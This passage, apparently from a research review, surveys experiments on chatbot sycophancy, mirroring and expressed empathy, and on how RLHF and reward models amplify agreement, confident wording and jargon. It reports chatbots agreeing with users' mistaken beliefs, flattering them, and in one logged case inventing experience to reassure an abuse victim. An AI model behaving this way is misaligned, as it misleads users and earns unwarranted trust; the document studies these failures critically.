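Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted affirming replies more, while Yu and Rau found that strong validation reduced trust. Both findings can be right if trust rises and then falls as validation increases. Cheng and colleagues compared disapproval with approval and nothing in between, so their experiment could only show which of the two people trusted more. Yu and Rau found the most trust in the middle of that range.

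The experiments also differed in that Yu and Rau's participants read about conflicts that were not their own. People may be more critical of flattery when it is not really about them, but this is unlikely to be the main reason the results differed, because Cheng and colleagues found at least as large a gain in trust with imagined conflicts as with real ones.

A more plausible reason is that Yu and Rau's participants saw many replies. Judging from the paper's statistics, each person rated about ten, probably covering all five levels, which would make effusive praise easier to notice. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with imagined conflicts, each participant read only one reply.

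Even when people can compare AIs, they may prefer talking to one that affirms them without thinking it has the best judgment. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with three unlabelled AIs, one that affirmed them, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. Of these people, 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the affirming AI. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call their choice the most objective.

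The three AIs in that experiment had identical instructions about tone, so the affirming one agreed with people without being told to be effusive. Yu and Rau's strongest replies, by contrast, were designed to be flattering and deferential. Crude flattery is therefore a plausible cause of the fall in trust, which fits Sun and Wang's finding that compliments made agreement look fake. Nobody has yet tested this directly by holding the amount of agreement constant and varying only how crude the flattery is.

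Two large experiments with ordinary chatbots support part of this account. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One version had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy first, one to be supportive, and one to agree even at the expense of the facts. They also tested how often each version answered correctly after a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer.

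| Version | Correct under pressure | Compared with the default, in users' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 82% | Less trusted, respectful and satisfying |
| Default | 60% | – |
| Supportive | 45% | No significant difference |
| Agreement first | 9% | No significant difference |

People rated their trust in the default version at 4.26 out of 5 and in the accuracy-first version at 3.73. Making the default more sycophantic did not increase trust. Naveed and Fain offer the possible explanation that its designers may already have brought it to about the level of agreement that users like. Their instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have trusted the accuracy-first version less because of how it disagreed. The users also never saw the factual test, so they did not knowingly choose a less accurate model.

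In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people make decisions with the help of either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in the choice they were leaning towards. People rated the more sycophantic chatbot as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though that difference was only marginally significant (p < .10).

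Together, these experiments suggest that a chatbot gains trust by not opposing the user, but gains little or no more by going beyond moderate support. Heavy flattery could still do harm even when people see through it, because they can dislike a chatbot's manner and still act on what it says.

### Effects on work and decisions

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) measured how people used a sycophantic model's help. They asked 24 students with basic knowledge of machine learning to repair two faulty programs, each containing four planted errors. Each student used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Before starting, students wrote down what they thought was wrong, so the chatbots had some mistaken beliefs to agree with.

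The researchers scored each repaired program from 0% (the faulty original) to 100% (every error fixed). Students improved the program by an average of 49% with the less sycophantic chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one. They asked both chatbots a similar share of misguided questions and followed suggestions from each about equally often, but they spent more of their time following bad suggestions with the sycophantic chatbot. One student asked about a problem the program did not have, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several turns trying to make the code run.

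The students rated the two chatbots about equally for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment. Only seven of the 24 noticed a difference related to sycophancy. Five noticed a different kind of difference, such as formatting, and 12 noticed none. Some blamed themselves, including one who thought they had done worse with the sycophantic chatbot because they had asked uninformed questions.

This is the clearest evidence here that people can over-rely on a chatbot without a matching change in how much they say they trust it, but the experiment was small and its results varied widely. The gap between the two chatbots is also probably larger than it would be between ordinary ones, because a separate model that knew the planted errors told both chatbots which of the student's beliefs were mistaken. The less sycophantic chatbot could use this information to correct the student, whereas a normal assistant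 would have to find the mistakes itself.

Agreement did less harm in the easier task that Naveed and Fain gave to another 198 people. Participants drafted two emails, one to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them using feedback from one of the four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Those with the accuracy-first version added about 15 words, compared with about 7 for those with the supportive version. The finished emails did not differ significantly in quality, as scored by another language model. Many people can write a decent complaint without help, so a critical assistant had less to correct.

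Unlike these experiments, Conlon and Schwardmann's compared a sycophantic AI with no AI at all. It used 30 decisions from economics, such as how much of $3 to give to a stranger or how to invest a sum of money. Each person made ten of them. Before each decision, they said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking to a chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported a person's leaning than one that opposed it. Even so, people who started on opposite sides ended up closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, than people who had decided alone. The two sides would have moved apart if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% predicted that the sides would move apart. On questions with a correct answer, people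 also became more accurate, by 0.12 standard deviations.

A biased adviser can still be useful if it mentions things the person had not considered. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people also expect a chatbot to favor their side and make allowance for it. This would explain why the more sycophantic version, which favored their side more than they were used to, narrowed the gap between the two sides less. But it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chatbot did.

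Bo and colleagues' result fits this reading. Students with the sycophantic chatbot did not make the program significantly worse, but they missed most of the improvement a more critical assistant could have brought. In both experiments, the measurable harm from extra agreement was that users got less help. The harm could be greater for users who arrive with a harmful plan they would have dropped if left alone, but neither experiment tested this.

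### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Researchers need to observe more than one conversation to tell whether people get used to flattery or come to depend on it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* includes a three-week trial that randomly assigned 1,364 people to an affirming, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing or considering something unwise, so that uncritical support could do harm.

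People who talked to the affirming AI felt more understood than people who talked to the neutral one, and this difference grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also found it more helpful and reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. They were no more certain of their own views than the neutral AI's users, so greater certainty does not seem to explain the extra influence.

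By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask the AI for personal advice as to ask friends and family. That gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral AI. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. Both effects are small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure.

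In the three-week trial, people with the affirming AI did not rate themselves significantly higher against the average person than those with the neutral one did, and their intellectual humility was about the same. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people who had talked to an agreeable model held more extreme views and rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. In the trial, the affirming AI's advice did focus more on the user and show less concern for others than the neutral AI's.

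## What mirroring and expressions of empathy do to users

A chatbot can seem close to a user by writing the way they write or responding to how they feel, even without praising or agreeing with them. Experiments on these moves have mostly measured how much people like a chatbot or say they trust it, and few have measured whether people believe what it tells them.

### How researchers measure mirroring

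The usual measure is called language style matching. It compares how often two texts use function words, such as "the", "I", "of" and "not". People choose these words with little thought and need them whatever the topic, so they reveal more about style than about content. Ireland and colleagues published a widely used formula in 2011. It sorts function words into nine categories and scores each category like this:

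category score = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b + 0.0001)

Here a and b are the percentages of words in each text that belong to the category. The 0.0001 prevents division by zero when neither text uses the category. The overall score is the average of the nine, and 1 is a perfect match. Here are three of the categories with invented figures:

| Category | Share of the user's words | Share of the chatbot's words | Score |
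|---|---|---|---|
| Personal pronouns | 15% | 9% | 0.75 |
| Articles | 4% | 6% | 0.80 |
| Negations | 2% | 1% | 0.67 |

The average of these three is 0.74. Negations get the lowest score although the texts differ by only one word in a hundred, because the formula divides by how common the category is. This makes the measure unreliable for short messages. If a ten-word message contains one "not" and the reply contains none, the score for negations is zero.

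The measure also misses some obvious mirroring, such as a chatbot copying a user's "lol", emoji or spelling mistakes, because it counts only function words.

### An experiment in which mirroring backfired

People who match each other's style more closely in conversation tend to have better rapport. Brandt and Wang (2025), in *The Adaptation Paradox*, tested whether a chatbot could build rapport by deliberately matching its user's style. They had 162 adults in the United States chat for ten minutes with a companion chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot kept to one "helpful, friendly, and moderately formal" style. For the other half, software analysed the function words in the user's last five messages before each reply and used the result to instruct the chatbot how to write, such as to be casual and social.

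People were less satisfied with the mirroring chatbot than with the one that had a fixed style, and found it less personal and less humanlike. Trust did not differ significantly between the two (p = .056). People even rated the fixed-style chatbot as having adapted to them more (4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.74 for the mirroring one).

Brandt and Wang suggest that the mirroring chatbot's style changed too much from one reply to the next, so it seemed to have no stable character, but they did not test this explanation. None of the differences they found would remain significant after a standard correction for testing seven main outcomes. The correction requires a p-value below about .007, and their strongest result, for satisfaction, had a p-value of .009.

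The software also did little to increase mirroring. It kept style matching from declining during the conversation, but the average matching score was about the same for both chatbots. The experiment therefore mostly tested an attempt to mirror users, rather than the effect of mirroring them. However, Brandt and Wang cite earlier work in which matching made a chatbot seem more trustworthy, particularly to users with a considerate way of talking.

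The same experiment compared mirroring with giving users control over the chatbot's appearance. People who designed the chatbot's avatar by describing it felt more rapport (3.96 out of 5) than people who picked a ready-made one (3.53). But neither group differed significantly from people whose chatbot had no avatar, so it is unclear whether designing an avatar increased rapport or picking a ready-made one reduced it.

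### Friendly and direct chatbots

A chatbot can also use the same friendly style with everyone. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) asked people to find an embassy on a map of a fictional city. A friendly chatbot guided 155 people, a curt one guided 157, and another 158 clicked through written directions instead.

People who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied than those who used the curt one, by 6 points on a scale from 19 to 133, and more of them found the embassy (76% compared with 62%). However, the chatbots' instructions differed in more than tone. The friendly one was told to repeat the directions patiently if the user got confused, while the curt one was forbidden to suggest any follow-up. This extra help could explain why more of the friendly chatbot's users found the embassy.

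The people with written directions did best, but their directions included details that the chatbots gave only on request, such as which of several churches was the right one.

People's satisfaction with the conversation was a poor measure of whether the chatbot had helped them. Those who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't. People who often used chatbots in daily life were more satisfied but less likely to find it. Derner and colleagues did not measure trust, and the chatbots were always meant to give correct directions, so the experiment cannot show whether friendliness leads people to follow wrong ones.

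A chatbot's style can also change how much people trust it without a matching change in their behaviour. In *The Bots of Persuasion*, Genç, Niforatos and colleagues (2026) had 360 people each talk about a charity with one of eight chatbots, which varied in optimism, authority and emotional appeal. People considered the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and less competent, but tended to donate more after talking to them.

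### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the qualities that make people trust a chatbot. They distinguished cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) from affective empathy (sharing the feeling), though a chatbot can only appear to have either.

Researchers told Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and competence to 58 people, and of the two kinds of empathy to another 57. Each person had 18 exchanges about one topic, such as biology or relationship advice, with two exchanges for each of the nine combinations of levels. Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second exchange. The table shows how much ratings rose between the minimal and maximal levels.

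| Quality | Trust | Human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.31 | No significant effect |
| Warmth | +0.60 | +1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.50 | +0.37 |
| Affective empathy | No significant effect | +0.49 |

Competence affected trust far more than anything else did, which is reassuring because people should trust a capable chatbot more. The trust gained from warmth is more likely to be unearned, because the chatbot was competent equally often at every level of warmth. Nearly all of that gain came between minimal and medium warmth. This may be why Cheng and colleagues found no overall effect of warmth on trust, since their less warm replies were neutral and possibly not cold enough to put people off.

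The result for cognitive empathy is harder to interpret. Telling the chatbot to show more of it raised people's ratings of its cognitive empathy by only 0.31 points, but their ratings of its competence by 0.80. People may have trusted these replies more because the replies were, or only seemed, more capable.

The experiment produced more than 2,000 exchanges, but from only 115 people, whose average age was 21 and who mostly came from one university's pool of volunteers. Collecting more exchanges per person makes each person's ratings more precise but doesn't make the group more representative. The analysis accounted for some people giving higher ratings in general, but not for some responding more strongly to warmth, so it probably overstates the precision of the results. The experiment could also have missed a small effect of affective empathy on trust. People rated the versions one after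 another, so they could compare warm replies with cold ones.

Kadambi and colleagues measured trust only through ratings and did not test whether people accepted wrong answers more readily from a warm chatbot. Testing this would require pairs of answers that differ in warmth but not accuracy, especially since training for warmth can make a model less accurate.

### Saying "I" and adding a voice

An earlier and much larger experiment varied smaller details. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024), 2,165 adults in the United States asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions about medication, health, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, except for an opening of either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Half the participants only read the answers, and the other half also heard a synthetic voice speak them.

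People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate, although it added no information, but they were no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The word "I" had no overall effect on perceived accuracy. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but had the opposite effect for answers about careers. Cohn and colleagues offer possible reasons for this pattern but did not test them, and people may have stopped reading an introduction that was the same every time. Neither the voice nor the "I" changed how trustworthy people found the system overall.

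People who found the system more humanlike also trusted it more, but seeming human may not be what creates the trust. The later results from Kadambi and colleagues suggest that the two can vary separately. Competence raised trust without making the chatbot seem more human, while affective empathy did not detectably raise trust even though it made the chatbot seem more human. Kim and colleagues' comparison of first-person and impersonal hedges also gives little reason to think that the word "I" matters much in itself.

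### Readers find model replies more empathic

In many experiments, people have rated how empathic supportive replies by language models and by humans are. Gueorguieva and colleagues cite a 2026 review by Ong and colleagues in which all 19 effects favoured the models, by an average of 0.54 standard deviations. If ratings are normally distributed, a randomly chosen model reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen human one about 65% of the time.

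Reviews of health care found larger differences. Howcroft and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, identified 15 studies. Thirteen favoured AI, and two, both in dermatology, favoured humans. The average difference was 0.87 standard deviations. *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* reported an average of 1.02, but from only four studies with quite different results.

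Length does not fully explain why readers find the models more empathic than people. In the first study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, readers found all three models more empathic, even though two of them wrote shorter replies than the humans did, averaging 147 and 166 words compared with 234. The models tend to reflect and validate in a fixed order, which may be part of the explanation.

These ratings come mostly from people reading someone else's exchange. Howcroft and colleagues point out that the health-care studies used such readers in place of patients, and left out tone of voice and facial expressions, which doctors can also use to show empathy.

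### The effect of an AI label

Experimenters have also given people the same reply with different labels. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that readers find a reply less empathic when told an AI wrote it, whether or not one did. This is a common finding, but the effect may be small for some kinds of text.

Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, used 100 pieces of advice for a friend facing a break-up, half written by people and half by GPT-4. They labelled the advice as human, as AI or not at all, and 641 people rated it on five-point scales. Average satisfaction was 4.02 with GPT-4's advice and 3.58 with human advice. The label mattered less, with GPT-4's advice rated 4.13 when people thought a person had written it and 3.91 when they thought an AI had. The label's overall effect was not significant at the researchers' strict threshold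 of .01 (p = .038). Across this experiment and another with 500 people, there was limited evidence of a penalty for the AI label.

The researchers deliberately chose the texts that sounded most human, which may have weakened the effect of the AI label. Their participants were also judging advice for someone else. Festor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people shared an emotional experience of their own. In that experiment, the AI label did reduce perceived empathy, and people were willing to wait much longer for a reply from a human.

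### Does empathy make advice more believable?

If empathic wording makes advice more believable, the first of these findings implies that chatbots benefit from it more than human advisers do. People usually know when they are talking to a chatbot, so the label effect may lower their ratings of its empathy, but a lower rating need not mean less influence. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted a reply less when they thought an AI had written it, yet it swayed their judgement about as much.

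Most of the studies in these reviews cannot settle the matter because they measured empathy and not belief. Festor and colleagues asked whether people would be satisfied with the advice, which is closer to belief, but researchers cannot mark advice about a break-up right or wrong. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, did measure trust. They used ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to patients' questions, and varied which of the two people thought they were reading. But ChatGPT's answers differ from physicians' in medical content as well as sympathy, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of sympathy.

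### How trust grows among people who confide in chatbots

Interviews and chat logs can show where these moves appear in ordinary use. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) followed 24 people who regularly used chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude for emotional support. They kept diaries for two weeks and then gave interviews, and 22 of them shared a total of 75 conversations.

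The chatbots reflected 14 participants' feelings back to them, often with openings like "It sounds like you're going through...". They also adopted the style or favourite words of 10 participants, calling one "mate" and another "brother". When one user began a message with a remark in brackets that included "lol", the chatbot began its reply with "LOL", also in brackets. The chatbots did not mirror the length of users' messages, averaging 266 words per message to the users' 38.

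The chatbots also asked personal questions early in 42 of the 75 conversations. Models almost never did this in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues, where each wrote a single reply and could not receive an answer.

Users asked for much of the matching. Seventeen of the 24 users described learning to shape the chatbot's replies, and some linked this directly to trust. One liked a chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond". Another trusted it a bit more because their instructions had been so specific. But a chatbot's ability to follow instructions about style is poor evidence that its advice is good.

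Volpato and colleagues suggest that this kind of customisation may create familiarity, which can feel like trust even though the person has never weighed the risks of relying on the chatbot. Eleven participants described using chatbots more habitually or feeling closer to them as their trust grew.

In one conversation, a participant who had cut off contact with an abusive relative was afraid the relative would find them. The chatbot said it had seen many people in the same situation and that no abuser had found or harassed any of them. It had no such experience, and someone who believed the chatbot might take fewer precautions.

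Most participants did not accept everything they read. Eleven had checked a chatbot's information against sources or their own knowledge, and 12 worried about flattery or dependence. The study had no comparison group, so it can show how people explain their trust but not whether mirroring caused it. All participants were already frequent users, so the study probably missed people whom the same moves had put off.

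### Reflection and hedged empathy on their own

None of the experiments here tests reflection or hedged empathy on its own, with both correct and incorrect advice. Kadambi and colleagues varied empathy as a whole, and the comparisons between humans and models varied everything at once. We therefore don't know whether "That sounds like it could be hard" makes users more likely to believe the next sentence.

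A researcher could test these effects by adapting the flattery experiment outlined earlier to questions that worry people, such as whether two medicines are safe together. The experiment would compare answers that open with a reflection, with hedged empathy, or with sympathy that assumes the person feels a particular way.

Reflection, or restating a user's question, can help the user spot a misunderstanding. If the chatbot names the wrong medicine, the user has a good reason to doubt its answer. Experiments on reflection should therefore include some restatements with mistakes like this, to test whether people notice them or are reassured anyway.

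## Checking whether training on human preferences favours the moves

RLHF can teach a model to flatter people even if nobody intends it to, as long as the people who compare its replies choose the flattering ones slightly more often. To find out whether this happens with a particular move, a researcher can make three checks:

1. Do raters choose replies with the move more often than similar replies without it?
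2. In a matched pair, does the reward model score the reply with the move higher?
3. Does the model use the move more after RLHF than its last checkpoint before RLHF did? (A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model at some stage of training.)

One check can't replace another, because a reward model may favour a move that raters don't care about, and a model may already use a move heavily before RLHF begins.

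### How a slight preference can become a habit

Suppose two replies are identical except that one contains a compliment, and raters choose that one 60% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for preferences, a 60% preference corresponds to a score difference of 0.4 points, because 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) is about 0.60. A reward model that fits these choices will therefore add 0.4 points to a reply's score for a compliment.

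RLHF then adjusts the language model to make the following quantity as large as possible:

average score − penalty strength × distance from the starting model

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. For each prompt, the best possible solution is:

new probability of a reply = old probability × e^(score / penalty strength) / Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the same for every reply to a prompt, so it cancels out when we compare two replies. With a penalty strength of 0.1, a bonus of 0.4 multiplies the odds of a compliment by e^(0.4 / 0.1) = e^4, or about 55. If 30% of replies contained a compliment before training, the odds were 3:7, or about 0.43. Training raises them to about 23.4, so about 96% of replies contain one.

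The table shows the same calculation for other preferences and penalties, always starting from 30%.

| Raters choose the compliment | Bonus | Share after training, penalty 1 | Penalty 0.2 | Penalty 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of the time | 0.08 | 32% | 39% | 49% |
| 55% of the time | 0.20 | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% of the time | 0.40 | 39% | 76% | 96% |

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common on a prompt exactly when the average of e^(score / penalty strength) is higher among the starting model's replies with the behaviour than among those without it.

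First, it assumes that replies with and without compliments are otherwise equally good. If every reply with a compliment contained an error that lowered its score by 0.4 points, the error would cancel the bonus and training would not change the share of such replies. When the penalty is weak, a few replies with extremely high scores can also outweigh all the others.

Second, it assumes that the model compliments the user in 30% of its replies to each prompt. If the model always complimented the user on 30% of prompts and never on the rest, training would have nothing to amplify, because it can only choose among replies the model sometimes gives. For the same reason, Shapira and colleagues expect little amplification when a model almost always gives the same answer, whatever the user believes.

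Third, it assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences perfectly and that training reaches the best possible solution. Real reward models learn from limited data, and real training has limited computing power. The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the scores, so a penalty of 0.1 at one company may not match 0.1 at another. The 96% is therefore the result for an idealised process and does not predict how any real chatbot would behave.

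Raters can favour a move in most comparisons without giving it a bonus on average. Suppose that in nine out of ten pairs they choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time, but in the tenth, where agreeing would be dangerous, they choose it only 2% of the time. The log-odds are +0.41 in each of the nine pairs and −3.89 in the tenth, so their average is slightly below zero. Gentle training would make agreement slightly rarer.

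Amplification can also make a cue almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. In an earlier example, a model used confident wording in 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If training multiplies the odds of that wording by 55 in both groups, the shares become 99.8% and 98.8%. The likelihood ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.01, and the chance that a confident answer is right drops from 78% to about 70%, the model's overall accuracy. This can happen even if the reward model gives confident wording the same bonus in right and wrong answers.

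### Do raters prefer agreement and praise?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studied 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, a preference dataset released by Anthropic. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic. A statistical model then estimated how each feature affected the human raters' choices.

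Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply raters chose, though not always the strongest. Raters were also more likely to choose truthful replies. No single feature changed the chance that raters would choose a reply by more than about 6 percentage points. Even so, in the idealised calculation above, a 56% preference and a penalty of 0.1 would increase the share of replies containing a move from 30% to 83%.

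This analysis didn't separate users who were right from users who were wrong, and agreeing with someone who is right isn't a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction in three datasets, including HH-RLHF. An LLM judge labelled whether the user's claim was valid and rated how far each reply agreed with the user, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In about 92% of test cases, the judge matched human verdicts on whether agreement was inappropriate.

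| Dataset | Who chose | Chosen reply agreed more | Equally | Less | Chosen reply agreed more, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users comparing two models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Among pairs that differed in agreement, raters in the first two datasets chose the more agreeable reply 59% of the time, close to the 60% in the compliment example. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the preference weak, and it looks weak in the first three columns of percentages because those include many tied pairs, which give no evidence of which kind of reply people prefer. The pairs that differed in agreement also differed in many other ways, so agreement may not be why raters chose as they did.

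The preference for agreeable replies was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. When users made a correct factual claim, the chosen reply was the more agreeable one about 14 percentage points more often than the rejected reply was, in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. This supports a milder interpretation of the 2023 result, in which raters were partly rewarding models for agreeing with users who were right.

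The results differed between datasets when users were wrong. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the same margin was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So whether raters reward undeserved agreement seems to depend on who they are and what they are asked to do. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even deserved agreement in a dataset could teach a reward model to favour agreement in general.

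Matched pairs of replies isolate the move better. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite replies to be more sycophantic, with phrases such as "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" They then collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. People preferred the sycophantic version only about half the time, which fits the evidence that crude flattery wins people over less than quiet agreement does.

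The raters in that experiment hadn't written the questions, which may have affected their ratings. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to think a reply that repeats it is correct. The results so far fit this conjecture, since Chatbot Arena's users write their own prompts and Bharadwaj's raters did not, but the studies differ in too many other ways to test it. A direct test would have the people who wrote the prompts and a group of strangers rate the same replies.

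### Do raters see through confident wording?

Raters may choose a confident reply because they like confidence, or because they miss its mistakes. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found evidence that raters miss mistakes. They gave several language models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowdworkers rated the quality of the outputs, another marked their errors, and a third rated how assertive they were. The researchers also carefully marked 300 examples for each type of error themselves, as a standard for comparison.

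Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive text. The cautious outputs contained fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers thought they contained more. Assertiveness also correlated strongly with quality ratings (0.68), although good answers might simply sound more assertive.

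In a separate part of the study, factual errors lowered an output's overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters can spot a refusal at a glance but have to work to find a factual error. The study used models and crowdworkers from 2023, and newer models make subtler mistakes, which should be harder for raters to catch. But companies can now pay specialists or give raters fact-checking tools, so these results may not describe current preference data.

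Sharma and colleagues used 266 common misconceptions to test how well raters catch errors. Crowdworkers without internet access chose between a reply that corrected the user and explained why, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the mistake. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The persuasive replies were stronger than an ordinary chatbot's would be, because the researchers generated 4,096 candidates for each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

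### What reward models score highly

A reward model can exaggerate its raters' habits or acquire ones they never had, so researchers audit it separately, using matched pairs of replies. To build their pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite a reply to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original. Otherwise, only one reply in each pair would have shown signs of machine rewriting, and those signs might have affected the reward model's scores.

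Researchers tested how four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, respond to five features of text: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. The reward models favoured jargon and vague claims far more than people did, and for each of these two features they disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. This matters for unearned trust because such text can sound expert or thorough without giving the reader anything to check.

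The reward models scored the flattering version higher about as often as people preferred it, but often in different pairs. Before any attempt at correction, they disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

The raters' choices in the training data partly explain the pattern. When only one of two replies used jargon, raters had chosen it 54.4% of the time. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%. A reward model can turn such a preference into a much more consistent one, especially if jargon is easier to detect than expertise.

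*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, AAAI 2025) tested tone differently, by having a language model reword about 1% of the pairs in HH-RLHF while keeping their meaning. An open-source reward model's preference matched the human choice in 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after. Among the five features examined, changes in how positive a reply sounded were the only significant cause of the drop.

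The effect was small. When the reply that humans had chosen became less positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong reply were 1.13 times as high. For example, a switch rate of 10% would rise to about 11%. Positive tone is also broader than praise, because "Good news, the trains are running" is positive but doesn't flatter anyone.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested how stated confidence affects reward models' choices. The researchers took replies that people had chosen or rejected and added a line giving the model's confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. When they compared two copies of the same reply, one with a score of 7 or more and the other with 3 or less, the reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, even when people had rejected the reply. When the researchers gave low confidence to good replies and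 high confidence to bad ones, the reward models chose the bad replies much more often than before.

Raters may not have taught the reward models this directly. Leng and colleagues explain that preference data rarely contain replies with confidence scores, so the reward models probably carried over something they learned from other text, and researchers who checked only the raters would have missed it.

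*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Zhou and colleagues in which reward models scored plain statements highest, emphatic ones lower, and hedged ones lowest. Wu and colleagues found the same order when they measured how far each kind of wording moved people's beliefs. If training follows the reward models' scores, it should mostly remove hedges rather than add words like "undoubtedly", so a researcher who counts only emphatic words would miss the change.

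Reward models usually score factual replies above replies that agree with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them with public reward models. The factual replies had the higher average score on roughly 60% to 70% of prompts, so training on these scores should reduce sycophancy there. The agreeing replies scored higher on the remaining 30% to 40%.

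A correction also scores better if it includes an explanation. Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model behind Claude 2 scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction for 95% of misconceptions. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the sycophantic reply, but still scored the sycophantic reply higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Sycophantic replies may therefore score well partly because they are fuller than a bare correction, and not only because they agree with the user.

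### Does the trained model use the moves more?

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to apply a reward model, and it leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes N replies to a prompt and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest, so a larger N means stronger selection. Shapira and colleagues used this to test their theory. They divided prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, measuring this on replies from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy became more common on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less common where it favoured correction, as the theory predicts.

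They also found that a checkpoint from after RLHF was more sycophantic than one from before it. This is the right comparison for the third check, but it shows only the total effect of RLHF. RLHF changes many things at once, so something other than the reward for agreement could have caused the increase.

An earlier result from a commercial model was mixed. Sharma and colleagues measured sycophancy while Anthropic was training Claude 2 with reinforcement learning. The model's feedback on users' work increasingly depended on whether the users said they liked it, and it became more likely to repeat users' mistakes about who had written a poem. But when the researchers applied the same reward model to a different model through best-of-N sampling, that model repeated such mistakes less often and was less likely to change its answers to suit users' beliefs. The effect of a reward model evidently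 depends on the replies being scored and on how developers use it.

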